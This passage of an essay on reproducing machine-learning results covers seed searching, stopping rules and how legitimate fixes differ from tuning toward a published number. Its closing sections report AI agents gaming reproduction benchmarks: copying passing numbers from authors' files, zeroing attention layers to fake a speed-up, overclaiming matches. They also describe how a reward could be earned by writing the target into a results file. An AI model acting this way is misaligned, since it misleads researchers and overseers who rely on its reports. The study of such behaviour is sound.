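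If the first run matches, the match keeps its ratio of 33 even if the reproducer would have tried nine more seeds after a miss, provided the reader has good reason to believe it was the first run. The two sides of the statistical dispute more or less agree about this case. Berger and Wolpert consider runs that never happened irrelevant, and Mayo also rejects the idea that a result loses value because the researcher might have misbehaved if it had come out differently.

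The plan still matters when deciding beforehand whether a reproduction is worth running. The philosopher Andrew Backe argues that even people who accept the likelihood principle should consider the stopping rule when they judge how reliable an experiment is likely to be. A plan to try up to 100 seeds and report any match would "confirm" the inflated number in our example about 74% of the time. That experiment isn't worth running for someone who will see only a single match at the end.

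### Giving up after a miss

Some reproducers do the opposite. They run the program once or twice, miss the target and conclude that the paper doesn't reproduce.

A single miss is weak evidence against the published number. It happens 55% of the time if the number is right and 99% of the time if it is inflated, a likelihood ratio of 1.8 in favor of inflation. A score as low as 83.6 is much stronger evidence than knowing only that the run missed, for the reason above. Ten misses from a faithful program would be overwhelming evidence, with a ratio of about 350.

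The difficulty is the word "faithful". Suppose there is a probability $f$ that the program has a fault that prevents it from ever matching, whichever hypothesis is true. Ten misses then favour the inflated hypothesis by

$$\frac{f + (1-f)\times 0.872}{f + (1-f)\times 0.0025}$$

This is only 1.9 if $f$ is 50%, but 8.7 if $f$ is 10% and 70 if $f$ is 1%. More seeds are little help to a reproducer whose code may well have a bug, because every run shares the bug, so checking the code is more useful than running it again.

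Similarly, someone who gives up after a month might have succeeded in the second. Raff (2021), in *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, reanalyzed his 255 papers using survival analysis, a method from medicine. When a medical study ends, some patients are still alive, and researchers know only that they have survived at least that long. Statisticians call such observations right-censored. Leaving these patients out, or treating them as if they had died on the last day, would make survival look too short. Survival analysis instead uses each patient's known survival time as a minimum.

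Raff treats a successful reproduction as the event, and a failed attempt as a paper he might still have reproduced with more work. He could recover start and end dates for 90 of his 162 successes. Half of those took less than 53.5 days, but the average was 218.8 days because a few took years. The longest took four and a half years, on and off.

He then fitted a Cox model, a standard tool in survival analysis:

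$$\lambda(t \mid x) = \lambda_0(t)\,e^{x\cdot\beta}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the rate at which he reproduces not-yet-reproduced papers at time $t$, $\lambda_0$ is a baseline rate, $x$ lists a paper's features and $\beta$ measures how much each feature matters. Excellent readability multiplied the rate by about 4.5, and low readability cut it to about a quarter.

If Raff's timings are any guide, someone who gives up at the median time to success misses half of the reproductions that would eventually have succeeded. Failure by that point would then favour the "wrong number" explanation by at most two to one, even if a wrong number could never be matched. But the timings are in calendar days, during which Raff was often doing other things, so they don't show how many working hours are enough. He also had no dates for his failures. He assigned each one 218.8 days, assuming he had probably spent longer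 on them than on the successes, and got qualitatively similar results with 53.5 days.

A bigger problem is that standard survival methods assume the reason an observation ended is unrelated to how much longer the event would have taken. This is plausible when a reproducer runs out of money, but much less so when they stop because they have begun to doubt the paper. Raff seemed to reproduce papers faster when their authors had released code, even though he excluded any paper whose code he had looked at before reproducing it. The estimate is imprecise, but he suspects that he worked harder when he was more confident that a result would hold up. If so, papers people trust get more attempts, and therefore more chances to produce true or false matches.

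The model also counts every match as a genuine reproduction. In the running example, the inflated number has a 1.4% chance of a match on each run, so the average wait is 74 runs, compared with about two for a correct number. In survival data, that eventual match would look like a difficult paper that somebody finally reproduced. Timing the attempts is still useful because an unusually long wait is a warning sign, but the timing doesn't show whether the match came from fixing the program or from chance.

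Leaving failed reproductions unreported can also make an inflated number look confirmed. Suppose twenty people each run a correct program once, and only those who match the published number write it up. Each has behaved reasonably, and nobody has tried a second seed. If the published number is inflated, there is still a 24% chance that at least one of them will match it and publish.

### When stopping at a match is reasonable

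Stopping at a match is often sensible for someone who only wants a baseline, a working version of an existing method to modify or compare with something new. The same goes for someone checking that released code installed correctly. Researchers also learn less from testing the number again if many other groups have already obtained it independently.

Even then, a match on the twentieth seed doesn't show that the baseline typically scores 85.0. If the program averages 83.6, a new method that averages 84.6 is one point better but will look worse than the lucky run. The reproducer can avoid this by stopping the search at the match, then running the final program with several new seeds and using their average, even if it is below 85.0. This doesn't remove bugs, though. If the match depends on leaked test photographs, every method built on the same program will inherit the leak.

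Stopping at the first match can also leave a baseline poorly tuned. Raff cites work by Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, who tried to reproduce 18 papers on neural recommendation systems and succeeded with seven using reasonable effort. Better-tuned versions of older methods beat six of those seven. Someone who stops tuning an older method when it reaches its published score may be comparing their new method with a weak version of it.

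A reproducer who does want to test the published number can still stop early to save money, as long as they are equally willing to stop when the evidence goes against it. Robbins credits Abraham Wald with developing this kind of sequential test during the Second World War, mainly to inspect goods with fewer samples. The tester looks at each observation as it arrives, keeps every one, and stops when the evidence is strong enough in either direction. With a threshold of 20 to 1 and a program known to be correct, the reproducer in our example would have stopped after the first run, because its score of 83.6 is already 50 to 1 against the published number.

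## Telling a legitimate fix from tuning toward agreement

Most reproducers who miss a published number change their program before they run it again, and some of those changes are real repairs. Suppose the reproducer who got 83.6 rereads their code and notices that it crops the photographs differently than the paper describes. They correct this and get 84.9. They would probably never have noticed the error if the first run had matched, so a critic could say that they adjusted the program until its result agreed with the published one.

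The critic is right if the reproducer kept the new cropping because 84.9 is closer to 85.0, but not if they kept it because the paper describes it. Missing the published number is a good reason to look for a change, but whether the change is a legitimate fix depends on why the reproducer kept it.

To put this more exactly, let $E$ be all the evidence about a change except its effect on the distance to the target, and let $d$ be that effect. The change is an independently justified fix if $E$ supports it and the reproducer would make the same decision whatever $d$ turned out to be:

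$$\text{keep}(E, d) = \text{keep}(E, d') \quad \text{for all } d, d'$$

A reproducer who tunes toward agreement chooses a setting, a seed or a repair because it brings the result closer to the target, so the decision depends on $d$.

This condition applies to one change at a time, so a series of justified fixes can still end in a false match. In the two-bug example, the reproducer was right to fix bug A but should not have stopped there.

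### Six tests and their counterexamples

Nobody can inspect another person's reasons for a fix, and people often misjudge their own, so it helps to have tests based on outward signs. I know of none without exceptions, but six are useful.

The most direct test is to ask whether the reproducer would have kept the change if it had moved the score away from the published 85.0. This would catch a reproducer who put leaked photographs back into the training data because the score fell without them. A yes is more believable if the reproducer's log also contains fixes they kept even though the match got worse. But a reproducer can honestly answer yes and still be wrong about whether the change is legitimate. For example, someone who mistakenly thinks it is fine to train on the test photographs will keep doing so whatever happens to the score.

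Support from the paper, the authors' code or a unit test (a small check of one part of a program against a known answer) is stronger, because other people can verify it. This support is less reliable when the sources conflict. In the case where a paper gave a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and its scripts used $10^{-3}$, a reproducer could try both, keep whichever scored closer, and cite a source for it. The authors' code may also contain the bug that made the published number wrong.

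A reproducer can also write down what a change should do before running it. If they expect the new cropping to help mainly with animals near the edge of the picture, and it does, they probably understand the problem. But a correct prediction doesn't show that a change is legitimate, since training on test photographs would also raise accuracy as predicted. Some correct fixes have effects that nobody predicted, as when Rahtz's dropout correction stopped his program from learning.

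Another check is whether the change improves agreement on numbers the reproducer did not use to find it. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) describes an attempt to reproduce the language model BERT. After one million training steps, as in the original paper, the new models matched the original on SQuAD, a question-answering test, but did worse on GLUE, a collection of language tasks. After two million steps, they matched it on GLUE but did significantly better on SQuAD. Someone who looked only at GLUE could have doubled the training and reported a match. This check fails when the reproducer copies a mistake from the original, which improves agreement everywhere because the same mistake produced all the published numbers.

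A reproducer who corrects the data preparation for the paper's method should also correct it for the baselines. This guards against an unfair comparison, but it doesn't rule out a leak that helps every method equally. Some legitimate fixes apply to only one method, because only that method had the bug.

Finally, the reproducer can disclose the change. If a report gives the number of seeds tried and states that the reproducer kept the one closest to 85.0, readers can work out how little evidence the match provides. Disclosing the choice of seed doesn't stop it from being tuning, and a correct one-line repair is legitimate even if the reproducer forgets to mention it.

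The tests miss different mistakes. Asking about the reproducer's conduct won't reveal an honest mistake, and comparing the reproduction with the original work won't reveal one that the original authors also made.

### Why two scaling laws disagreed

A good example of legitimate repair comes from research on how large a language model to train with a given amount of computing power. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) both described the best model size $N^\star$ as a power of the computing budget $C$:

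$$N^\star(C) \propto C^{a}$$

Kaplan's group estimated $a$ at 0.88 and Hoffmann's at about 0.5. With ten times the computing power, the best model under Kaplan's law is about 7.6 times as large and trained on only 1.3 times as much text. Under Hoffmann's law, both increase about 3.2 times. Hoffmann's group used their law to train Chinchilla, which outperformed larger models trained with a similar amount of computing power.

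By then it was fairly clear which law worked better, but not why they differed. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million weights, on two collections of text. They first imitated Kaplan's setup and got an exponent close to his, then changed one thing at a time.

| Setup | Reason for the change | $a$ on RefinedWeb | $a$ on OpenWebText2 |
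|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan's | | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Count the computation in the model's last layer | Leaving it out understates the cost by about 10% for large models and 90% for small ones | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Shorten the warm-up, when the learning rate is still rising | Small models reached their best amount of training before the warm-up ended | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Lower the learning rate over each run | Hoffmann's group had suggested this as the cause | 0.571 | 0.574 |
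| Choose the batch size and optimiser settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate | With Kaplan's large batches, the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps | 0.497 | 0.518 |

Every change moved the exponent toward 0.5, which would look suspicious on its own, but the reasons in the second column don't depend on the exponent. Leaving out 90% of a small model's compute is an error even if correcting it makes two papers disagree more. The shorter warm-up and better settings also made the small models better at predicting text, so they would have been worth adopting even without Hoffmann's result for comparison.

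Porian and colleagues could also check their results against other numbers. They chose the optimiser settings on RefinedWeb only, and the same settings gave nearly the same exponent on OpenWebText2. Kaplan's paper contains a second estimate, 0.73, which corrects for the large batches by calculation. When Porian and colleagues kept their tuned settings but restored Kaplan's way of counting and his long warm-up, they got 0.717.

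They also rejected lowering the learning rate, although it brought the exponent slightly closer to Hoffmann's on both datasets. Most of the remaining gap stayed. The final version reached an exponent of 0.5 without this change, so they concluded that Hoffmann's explanation was wrong. Someone who kept every change that improved the match would have had no reason to remove it.

The target may still have had some influence. To save computing power, Porian and colleagues tuned each small model at 20 tokens of text per weight, the ratio Hoffmann's law recommends, and this could have favoured models trained at that ratio. They raise this problem themselves and think the effect is small, partly because their earlier settings already favoured small models trained on more text. Their main results also leave out the computation in the attention layers, which compare words with one another. Including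 it gives similar exponents but a slightly worse match at Chinchilla's scale, and they admit they can't tell which way of counting is better.

### A real bug found only because of a miss

Hoffmann's group had estimated their law in three ways. For the third, they fitted a formula for a model's error $L$, given its number of weights $N$ and the number of tokens $D$ it trained on:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta}$$

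Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They didn't have the original data, so they reconstructed 245 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published graph. They excluded five outliers from their main fit, and their results differed clearly from the published ones.

Other evidence suggested that the error was in the paper, though a reproducer in this position would normally suspect their own data, particularly after reading it off a graph. The published formula implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per weight, but the paper's two other methods gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla itself. The paper's confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's group had probably done fewer than 500. The new fit gave about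 20 tokens per weight, in line with the two other methods, which played no part in the refitting.

After Besiroglu and colleagues published their first version, the original authors confirmed that their program had averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them up. The average was so small that the fitting algorithm stopped before finding the best values. Rounding the results for publication made the formula fit even worse.

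The correction is legitimate even though a miss prompted it, because the new fit describes the reconstructed data better and the people who wrote the faulty program agree about the fault. If Besiroglu and colleagues had treated the published values as a target, they could have adjusted their own fitting algorithm until it also stopped early, and then reported a successful reproduction. The bug would have stayed in a method that *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) still calls widely used.

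The same principle applies when the bug is in the reproducer's program. The reproducer should keep the fix, even though they would never have found the bug if their result had matched the published number.

### The gzip classifier

In 2023 a simple method for sorting texts by topic attracted a lot of attention because it seemed to rival BERT without any training. It used gzip, a common file compression program. Similar texts compress well together because the second repeats much of the first. To label a new text, the method finds the two labelled texts that compress best with it and uses the label they share.

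The two nearest texts often have different labels, so the method needs a way to break the tie. Ken Schutte looked at the paper's code and found that in a tie it counted the answer as correct if either label was right. This scoring in effect gives the method two guesses whenever its neighbours disagree, while the competing methods got only one.

Opitz (2023), in *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification*, worked out what the method would score if it broke ties at random. If $O$ is the accuracy when every tie that includes the correct label counts as right, and $P$ is the accuracy when every such tie counts as wrong, the expected accuracy with two neighbours is

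$$\frac{O + P}{2}$$

| Dataset | gzip, generous scoring | gzip, random tie-breaking | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda news | 89.1% | 82.8% | 83.8% |
| Kirundi news | 90.5% | 80.7% | 87.9% |
| Swahili news | 92.7% | 84.2% | 89.7% |
| Average over seven datasets | 82.0% | 73.0% | 88.1% |

With the generous scoring, gzip beats BERT on all three African-language datasets. With random tie-breaking, it loses on all three.

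Suppose a reproducer breaks ties at random and gets 80.7% on the Kirundi news dataset, where the paper reports 90.5%. They search the authors' code, find the scoring rule and copy it. This change passes four of the tests but still gives a misleading accuracy. The authors' code supports it, anyone could predict that it would raise the score, it brings the other datasets into line, and the reproducer can disclose it.

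Treating the baselines equally would have exposed the problem with the comparison, since BERT got only one guess, but it wouldn't have corrected the numbers. Opitz also applied the generous scoring to a simple classifier that counts shared words, and the classifier beat gzip on six of seven datasets. That comparison was fair, but both methods scored about nine points higher than they would have on texts with unknown labels.

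The decisive objection to the rule is that a classifier in real use can't consult the correct answer. To see this, the reproducer has to ask what the number is supposed to measure, and none of the six tests covers that question.

Because of a separate bug, the program that loaded another of the paper's datasets, of Filipino posts about dengue fever, apparently supplied the same texts for training and testing. A user reported this on the dataset's page (selfhwa, in *Test data split maybe wrong?*), and the maintainers confirmed and fixed it. Before the fix, gzip scored a suspicious 99.8% with generous scoring. With random tie-breaking it scored 85.1%, because the second-closest text often had a different label from the exact copy. Correcting the ties alone was a legitimate fix, but it produced an ordinary-looking score and hid the clearest sign of the leak.

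### Copying a mistake to explain a number

*Distributed Representations of Sentences and Documents* (Le and Mikolov, 2014) introduced paragraph vectors, which represent a text as a list of numbers that a simple classifier can use. Le and Mikolov reported an error of 7.42%, or an accuracy of about 92.6%, at telling positive film reviews from negative ones in a dataset from IMDB.

Mikolov then took part in a reproduction. In *Ensemble of Generative and Discriminative Techniques for Sentiment Analysis of Movie Reviews*, Mesnil, Mikolov and colleagues (2014) got 88.73% with their own version. According to a footnote, they tried to close the gap with a different training technique suggested by Quoc Le, the original paper's first author. This gave 92.6%, but only when they did not shuffle the training and test data. They called that result invalid and put 88.73% in their table.

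Mesnil and colleagues matched the published number using a technique that an author of the original paper recommended. They rejected the result because it depended on the order of reviews in the files, which should make no difference to a sound method. They don't explain why the order mattered. One plausible reason is that the files grouped the reviews by label, so a review's position revealed something about its label. The footnote doesn't prove that the original experiment used unshuffled data, though the agreement is hard to see as a coincidence.

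A later result on the same reviews shows how to investigate such a suspicion properly. Thongtan and Phienthrakul (2019) reported 97.42% accuracy by combining two numerical descriptions of each review, and larger, newer models couldn't match it. Zhang and Arefyev (2022), in *The Document Vectors Using Cosine Similarity Revisited*, studied the code to learn why. The two descriptions came from files that listed the reviews in different orders, so the program usually joined descriptions of two different reviews with the same label. When Zhang and Arefyev paired the descriptions correctly, accuracy fell to 93.68%.

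They then put the mistake back deliberately, along with several variations, and ran each variation 30 times.

| How the program paired the two descriptions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| As in the original code | 97.42% |
| Both from the same review | 93.68% |
| Random reviews with the same label, in training and testing | 97.43% |
| Random reviews with the same label, in testing only | 96.58% |
| Random reviews with any label, in training and testing | 91.64% |
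| Random reviews with any label, in testing only | 61.80% |

Random pairing within a label reproduces the published number almost exactly, while random pairing across labels makes the score worse. So the extra accuracy came from using the correct labels to form the pairs. Zhang and Arefyev explain that most reviews are easy to classify, so a difficult review was usually paired with an easy one that had the same label, and the easy one determined the prediction.

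Copying a bug is legitimate here because it tests where the published number came from. They had already found the mismatched files in the code, so the score wasn't their only evidence, and the variations ruled out the possibility that any random pairing would help. They also left the bug out of the version they recommend. If they had stopped at 97.43% and announced that the method reproduced, they would have been tuning toward agreement.

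If the reproducer in the running example suspects that the authors chose their checkpoint by its test score, they can check by choosing their own checkpoint the same way and seeing whether accuracy rises from 83.6 to 85.0. A rise of 1.4 points would support the suspicion but not prove it, since other mistakes could have the same effect. The reproducer's estimate of the method's accuracy should remain 83.6.

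### Emails, hidden tricks and a convenient learning rate

An email from the authors is often the best evidence of what they did, though a configuration file or log saved at the time of the experiment is better still, because memories fade. If the reproducer writes that they got 83.6 and asks what they are missing, the authors will naturally think of things that raise the score and may, in good faith, end up tuning toward agreement. It is safer to ask for all the settings before mentioning the result, and to adopt even those that lower the score.

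Even an accurate reply from the authors only shows what they did, not whether their method was valid. Le's suggestion may well have described his own experiment correctly, but the resulting 92.6% was still invalid.

Code can show what was run more reliably than memory can. Suppose the reproducer finds that the authors' program averages the weights of the last few checkpoints, which the paper doesn't mention, and that doing the same raises the reproduced score from 83.6 to 84.8. Averaging weights is legitimate, and the reproducer should include it to repeat the authors' experiment. But the match now supports the method in the code, and the paper may credit its accuracy to something else. As with PPO's unreported details, averaging could account for most of the improvement. The reproducer should report both scores and try averaging on the baseline. If the baseline also gains 1.2 points and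 the authors didn't use averaging on it, their method's advantage is smaller than they thought.

A change is hardest to judge when the reproducer has two reasons for it. Suppose the paper omits the learning rate, so the reproducer tries five values, picks the one with the best validation score, and gets 84.9 on the test set, which matches the published number. They would admit that the match is part of why they trust the result. The change is still legitimate if they chose the five values and the selection rule in advance. The rule would have picked the same learning rate if the test score had been 83.2, so the match did not influence the choice.

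Suppose the best learning rate scores 87.3 on validation and 83.9 on test, and the second best scores 87.2 and 84.9. The reproducer keeps the second, arguing that a tenth of a point on the validation set is only noise. They are right about the noise, but if the test scores had been reversed, they would have kept the first and probably not thought about noise. The choice is therefore tuning toward agreement. They could avoid it by following the rule or by reporting both results.

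Choosing the learning rate with the best validation score can be sound, but the search is still flawed if the reproducer stops when the result matches the published number and would have tried five more values after a miss.

### When the published number is the only guide

The strongest objection to ignoring the published number while debugging is that many papers leave out details needed to reproduce their results. If a paper omits the learning-rate schedule, there is no code and the authors don't reply, the number may be the only remaining evidence of what they did. A reproducer who picks a schedule arbitrarily, misses the published result and blames the paper hasn't been rigorous, because they may have run a different experiment.

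Sometimes reasoning can resolve an ambiguity without comparing scores. OpenAI gives an example from its reimplementation of DQN, a program that learns to play video games. The DQN paper advises clipping an error term between −1 and 1, which could mean clipping the quantity that training tries to reduce or clipping a factor in the calculation of each update. Under the first reading, the quantity stops changing once an error is outside that range, so the program learns nothing from its biggest mistakes. That is a good reason to prefer the second reading, whichever one gives a score closer to the published number.

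Reproducers can also agree on a rule for filling gaps in a method's description. Reinke, Grab and Maier-Hein (2023), in *Challenge Results Are Not Reproducible*, rebuilt seven teams' entries to a competition on finding surgical instruments in images, using only the teams' written descriptions. When a description left something out, the reproducers looked first in the literature it cited, then in other literature, and finally at what most public implementations did. If two readings were equally likely, they trained a model for each and kept the one with the better validation score.

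This rule keeps the published scores out of the decisions, but following it didn't recover the original results. Both of the competition's rankings changed substantially, and each had a new winner. Reinke and colleagues mainly blame the descriptions, one of which left even the model's basic design unclear. Their experience supports the objection that, without the target as a guide, reproducers will sometimes fail to find out what the authors did.

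The objection is right that a published number can be evidence about the authors' choices. In the running example, suppose two plausible schedules average 83.6 and 84.2. If the published 85.0 is an honest result from a single run, it is more probable under the second schedule by a factor of

$$e^{(2.8^2 - 1.6^2)/2} \approx 14$$

So the reproducer has reason to think that the authors used the second schedule, but the strength of that reason depends on how much the reproducer already trusts the published number. If something else had inflated the number by 1.4 points, it would favour the first schedule by about two to one. Even a 10% chance of such inflation reduces the factor of 14 in favour of the second schedule to about 2.5, and at a 50% chance the number slightly favours the first.

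The reproducer may use the published number to work out what the authors did, but not to test whether the method really achieves 85.0. A reproducer who picked the second schedule because it scores closer to 85.0 can't then present that closeness as new evidence for the paper.

The reproduction team can test the inferred schedule on three other datasets from the paper. If it also matches those results without further changes, that is much better evidence for the schedule than the original match, although a mistake shared with the authors could still explain the agreement.

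A guess about what the original paper did is best supported when it is simple and explains many numbers. Hoffmann's paper lists the sizes and dimensions of 50 models. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the standard formula for calculating size from dimensions gave the wrong answer for all 50, with errors that averaged 7.4% and reached 15.2%. When they changed a single 4 in the formula to a 5, it matched 44 of the 50. They found the 5 by looking for agreement, but one whole number is very unlikely to fit 44 published figures by accident. Finding a learning-rate schedule that reproduces one published accuracy is much weaker evidence that the original work used that schedule.

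Schaeffer and colleagues tested Hoffmann's law without relying on the guess, by repeating the analysis with the published model sizes, the sizes from the standard formula and those from the altered one. All three gave about 20 tokens per weight, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on which of these sizes Hoffmann and colleagues used. But they also showed that adding a constant to every model's size, or distorting the sizes of large and small models differently, could change how the recommended ratio varies with the computing budget.

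A reproducer with two plausible schedules can do the same and report both averages, 83.6 and 84.2. They can add that the authors may have used the second schedule, since its average is closer to the published number.

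## AI agents told to match a published number

A person who keeps missing a published number will eventually get bored or run out of time, but an AI agent can change the program and run it again for as long as someone pays for the computing. At the $2 an hour that Salunkhe and colleagues assume for a high-end graphics processor, fifty 30-second training runs, each with a different seed, would cost less than a dollar in total.

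The pressure to match a published number can be more explicit for an AI agent than for a person, who may want a match without being asked for one. Whoever writes the agent's instructions can tell it to get 85.0%, make a match the condition for finishing the job, or reward matches while training the agent. A training reward has the widest effect because it changes the agent itself, and so affects every paper the agent works on afterwards.

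### A workflow that finishes only when everything matches

*Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) describes a workflow called Paper-replication, in which an agent gets a paper's text and figures but not the authors' code. The agent lists the computational claims it will reproduce, which Hans and Bilionis call targets, and works through them one at a time. A target can be a single number, a curve or the shape of a distribution.

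The agent can mark the job complete only if

$$V_{\text{spec}} \wedge V_{\text{progress}} \wedge V_{\text{report}} \wedge \bigwedge_{j=1}^{J}[s_j = \text{matched}] \wedge [a = \varnothing] \wedge [\text{report exists}]$$

The three $V$ terms are automatic checks that the agent has written down its method, that its records are consistent and support each match, and that its final report covers the results. $s_j$ is the status of target $j$, and $a$ is the agent's current target, which must be empty at the end. The condition on $s_j$ creates pressure to match, because an agent may document that it failed to reproduce a result but then can't complete the job.

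Agents often stop early, so Hans and Bilionis also queued ten follow-up prompts for each run, with instructions to reopen the files and continue until every target matches. The agent therefore has to keep working after a miss but can stop at a match, much like the reproducer who does the same.

They ran the workflow three times on each of four papers about using machine learning to solve or discover the equations of physical systems. The agent was OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4. All 12 runs finished, taking 1.2 to 13 hours each, and all 158 targets matched.

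The agents discarded or replaced 25 recorded executions of their programs, 21 of them on two papers about neural networks that learn physical laws. On one of those papers, the first run had 71 recorded executions, 11 of which were replaced, while the other two runs had 12 each and no replacements. Hans and Bilionis say that replacements happen when an agent has missed a detail of the method, filled a gap in the paper differently, rejected an earlier choice or had unstable training. Some of these are ordinary repairs, and others could be tuning toward the published number. Hans and Bilionis don't say how many of the 25 had each cause.

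The workflow has better safeguards than most reproductions by hand. It keeps failed and replaced executions in the log. Each matched result must be traceable to specific code, settings and a seed, and to the passages in the paper that justify the method. The checks compare file fingerprints to catch figures copied from the paper, and they reject a match if the only evidence for the method is that the output looks right. Hans and Bilionis acknowledge that an altered copy could get past the fingerprint check, though they saw no copying in these runs. Readers can also use the log to count roughly how many attempts were behind a match, which most reports leave out. The count is inexact because one recorded execution could train several models.

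The agent also has to write down its rule for judging each target before it judges the result. This stops it from loosening the rule after a failure, but it can still choose a generous rule at the start. To check for this, Hans and Bilionis set their own error thresholds, based on the accuracy reported in the papers, for 13 numerical claims that were each reproduced three times. Of the 39 results, 37 were within the thresholds. The other two had errors of 4.8% against a threshold of 1% and 16.4% against a threshold of 10%, but both counted as matches under the agents' own rules.

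The kind of rule also varied between runs. All three runs used the same kind for 19 of 20 claims in one paper, but for only 5 of 11 in another. The same claim was sometimes treated as a number to match and sometimes as a pattern to resemble. In the running example, 83.6 is a miss with a tolerance of 0.3 points and a match with a tolerance of 2 points. The gap would not matter under a rule that only requires the new method to beat an older one.

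The 158 matches out of 158 are hard to interpret. Many of the numerical claims in these papers concern how closely a method recovers a known equation or solution, so an agent that keeps improving its program gets closer to the true answer as well as to the published one. Some of the agents' estimates were more accurate than the printed ones. A published accuracy on photographs offers no such independent check. Hans and Bilionis also point out that they didn't test an agent without the workflow. They included no paper with a result known to be wrong, so the 12 runs can't show whether the workflow would lead agents to match wrong numbers too.

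### Fixed targets and an auditor

Salunkhe and colleagues chose one result from each of the 100 papers in their benchmark, RECLAIM, and fixed its published value and the definition of a match before any agent started, so the agent could not choose the rule. They usually picked the experiment that needs the least compute while still supporting the paper's main claim. For 62 papers, the agent's result must be within the paper's stated tolerance, or within 5% of the published value if the paper states none. For most of the others, it must beat a baseline or reach a threshold. The agent sees the published value but must work out the experiment's settings from the paper.

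Afterwards another model, Claude Sonnet 5, audits the agent's logs and files. It traces each reported number to the computation that produced it and scores the run from 0 to 10, where 8 or more counts as a reproduction. A faithful run that lands just outside the tolerance can get a 7, while a run that copies the number from the paper gets 0. The auditor can recalculate scores from saved outputs but doesn't repeat the experiment. Three people graded the runs without seeing the auditor's scores, and the auditor agreed with them fairly well about which runs had succeeded (an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

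| Result | Runs, out of 400 |
|---|---|
| The agent claimed a reproduction | 128 |
| The auditor confirmed a reproduction | 73 |
| The agent ran a faithful experiment but landed outside the tolerance | 76 |
| The agent's own result missed, and it reported a passing number from the authors' files | 9 |

Without the audit, the reproduction rate would have looked much higher, mostly because particular agents overclaimed. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 reproductions, but the auditor confirmed only 10 of its runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19, fewer than the 27 the auditor confirmed.

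The nine runs in the last row are the clearest cases of a target affecting the reported result. In each, the agent ran the right experiment, got a number that didn't pass, found one in the released files that did, and reported that one instead.

Other runs reached the same end in less obvious ways. One paper reports that replacing some of a language model's attention layers with a simpler calculation makes it generate text 1.2 times as fast. MiniMax-M2.7 first followed this method, but the speed-up fell short. It then made the layers return zeros, which is faster because it skips the calculation. The auditor disqualified the run.

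A run by Qwen3.6-27B shows how an agent can stop looking for bugs once it gets a good number. The paper it was reproducing reports that a route-planning method finds routes 3.25% longer than the best possible with an optional feature off, and 2.86% longer with it on. The authors' script mistakenly read the word "False" as true, so the feature was always on. The agent correctly identified this bug when two runs with different settings both gave 2.86%. But in its next step, it treated 2.86% as the result with the feature off, noted that this was better than the published 3.25%, and went on to report a reproduction.

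Setting the tolerance in advance doesn't guarantee that a match tests the paper's claim. One paper reports that a change to a language model's design lowers its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 26.73 to 25.76. DeepSeek-V4-Flash read the released code and found that a naming mismatch had disabled the change. Before training, it corrected the name and confirmed that the change now had an effect. The fix was independently justified. The new model scored 24.93, within 5% of 25.76, and the auditor accepted the reproduction.

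But the agent also trained a model without the change, which scored 25.07. The improvement shrank from 0.97 to 0.14, and the model without the change would also have passed the 5% rule. The agent trained only one model of each kind, so chance may explain some of the difference. The auditor noted the smaller gap but still counted the run as a success, because the fixed target was the single value 25.76.

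In the running example, a 5% tolerance on 85.0 is 4.25 points, so the first attempt, at 83.6, would count as a match. A tolerance this wide would helpfully remove the agent's reason to tune or try another seed, but the match would provide almost no evidence about whether the published number is 1.4 points too high.

### Do agents really chase the number?

There is some evidence that AI agents told to match a published number mostly fail. The most common mistake in RECLAIM, made in 63 of the 400 runs, was to write a new version of the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. On one paper, MiniMax-M2.7's version of the baseline scored 54.2%, while the published baseline scored 61.4%. The agent kept building on its version and finished at 40.8%, against a target of 65.9%.

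The agents also gave up easily. Runs that failed to reproduce a result used only 29% of their allotted computing time on average. In one run, MiniMax-M2.7 got 39% on a set of arithmetic problems where the paper reports about 46%. It reported the 39% with 31 of its 32 hours left, although its log includes the option of running another experiment.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, July 2026) found no significant reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers didn't intend, in two case studies. Two cases are too few to show that it is rare, and RECLAIM's auditor gave 55 of the 400 runs a zero for breaking its integrity rules. Some of those zeros were for measuring the wrong dataset or model rather than for trying to hit a target.

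The 63 unchecked programs show that agents can compare their work with a paper too little, but not that it is safe to adjust a program until it hits the target. If an agent gets 54.2% for a baseline that should score 61.4%, its program probably has a fault, which it can look for without touching the result it is supposed to test. In RECLAIM, the successful runs that had to rebuild part of a method usually made this kind of check before starting the expensive training.

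The agents' lack of persistence also depends on the set-up. Salunkhe and colleagues didn't send an agent back to work after a miss, whereas Hans and Bilionis queued ten prompts to do that. It may depend on the agent too. The two strongest agents in RECLAIM failed to check their work in 20 of 200 runs, compared with 43 of 200 for the two weakest. If that trend continues, better agents will compare their results with the paper more often. This should help them find their own bugs, but a wrong published number could also influence them more often.

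### Matching as a training reward

Suppose a developer trains an agent by reinforcement learning and gives it a reward of 1 for reporting a score within 0.3 points of the published 85.0, and 0 otherwise. If the method averages 83.6, an agent that runs a correct program once and reports the score earns 0.014 on average. Trying ten seeds raises this to 0.13, and adding a favourable change and ten more seeds raises it to 0.82. If nobody checks where the number came from, the agent can earn 1 every time by writing 85.0 into the results file.

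The effect on training is easiest to see in GRPO, a method that has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares the rewards. In one version, the adjustment for attempt $i$ out of $n$ depends on how much its reward $r_i$ exceeds the average of the others:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

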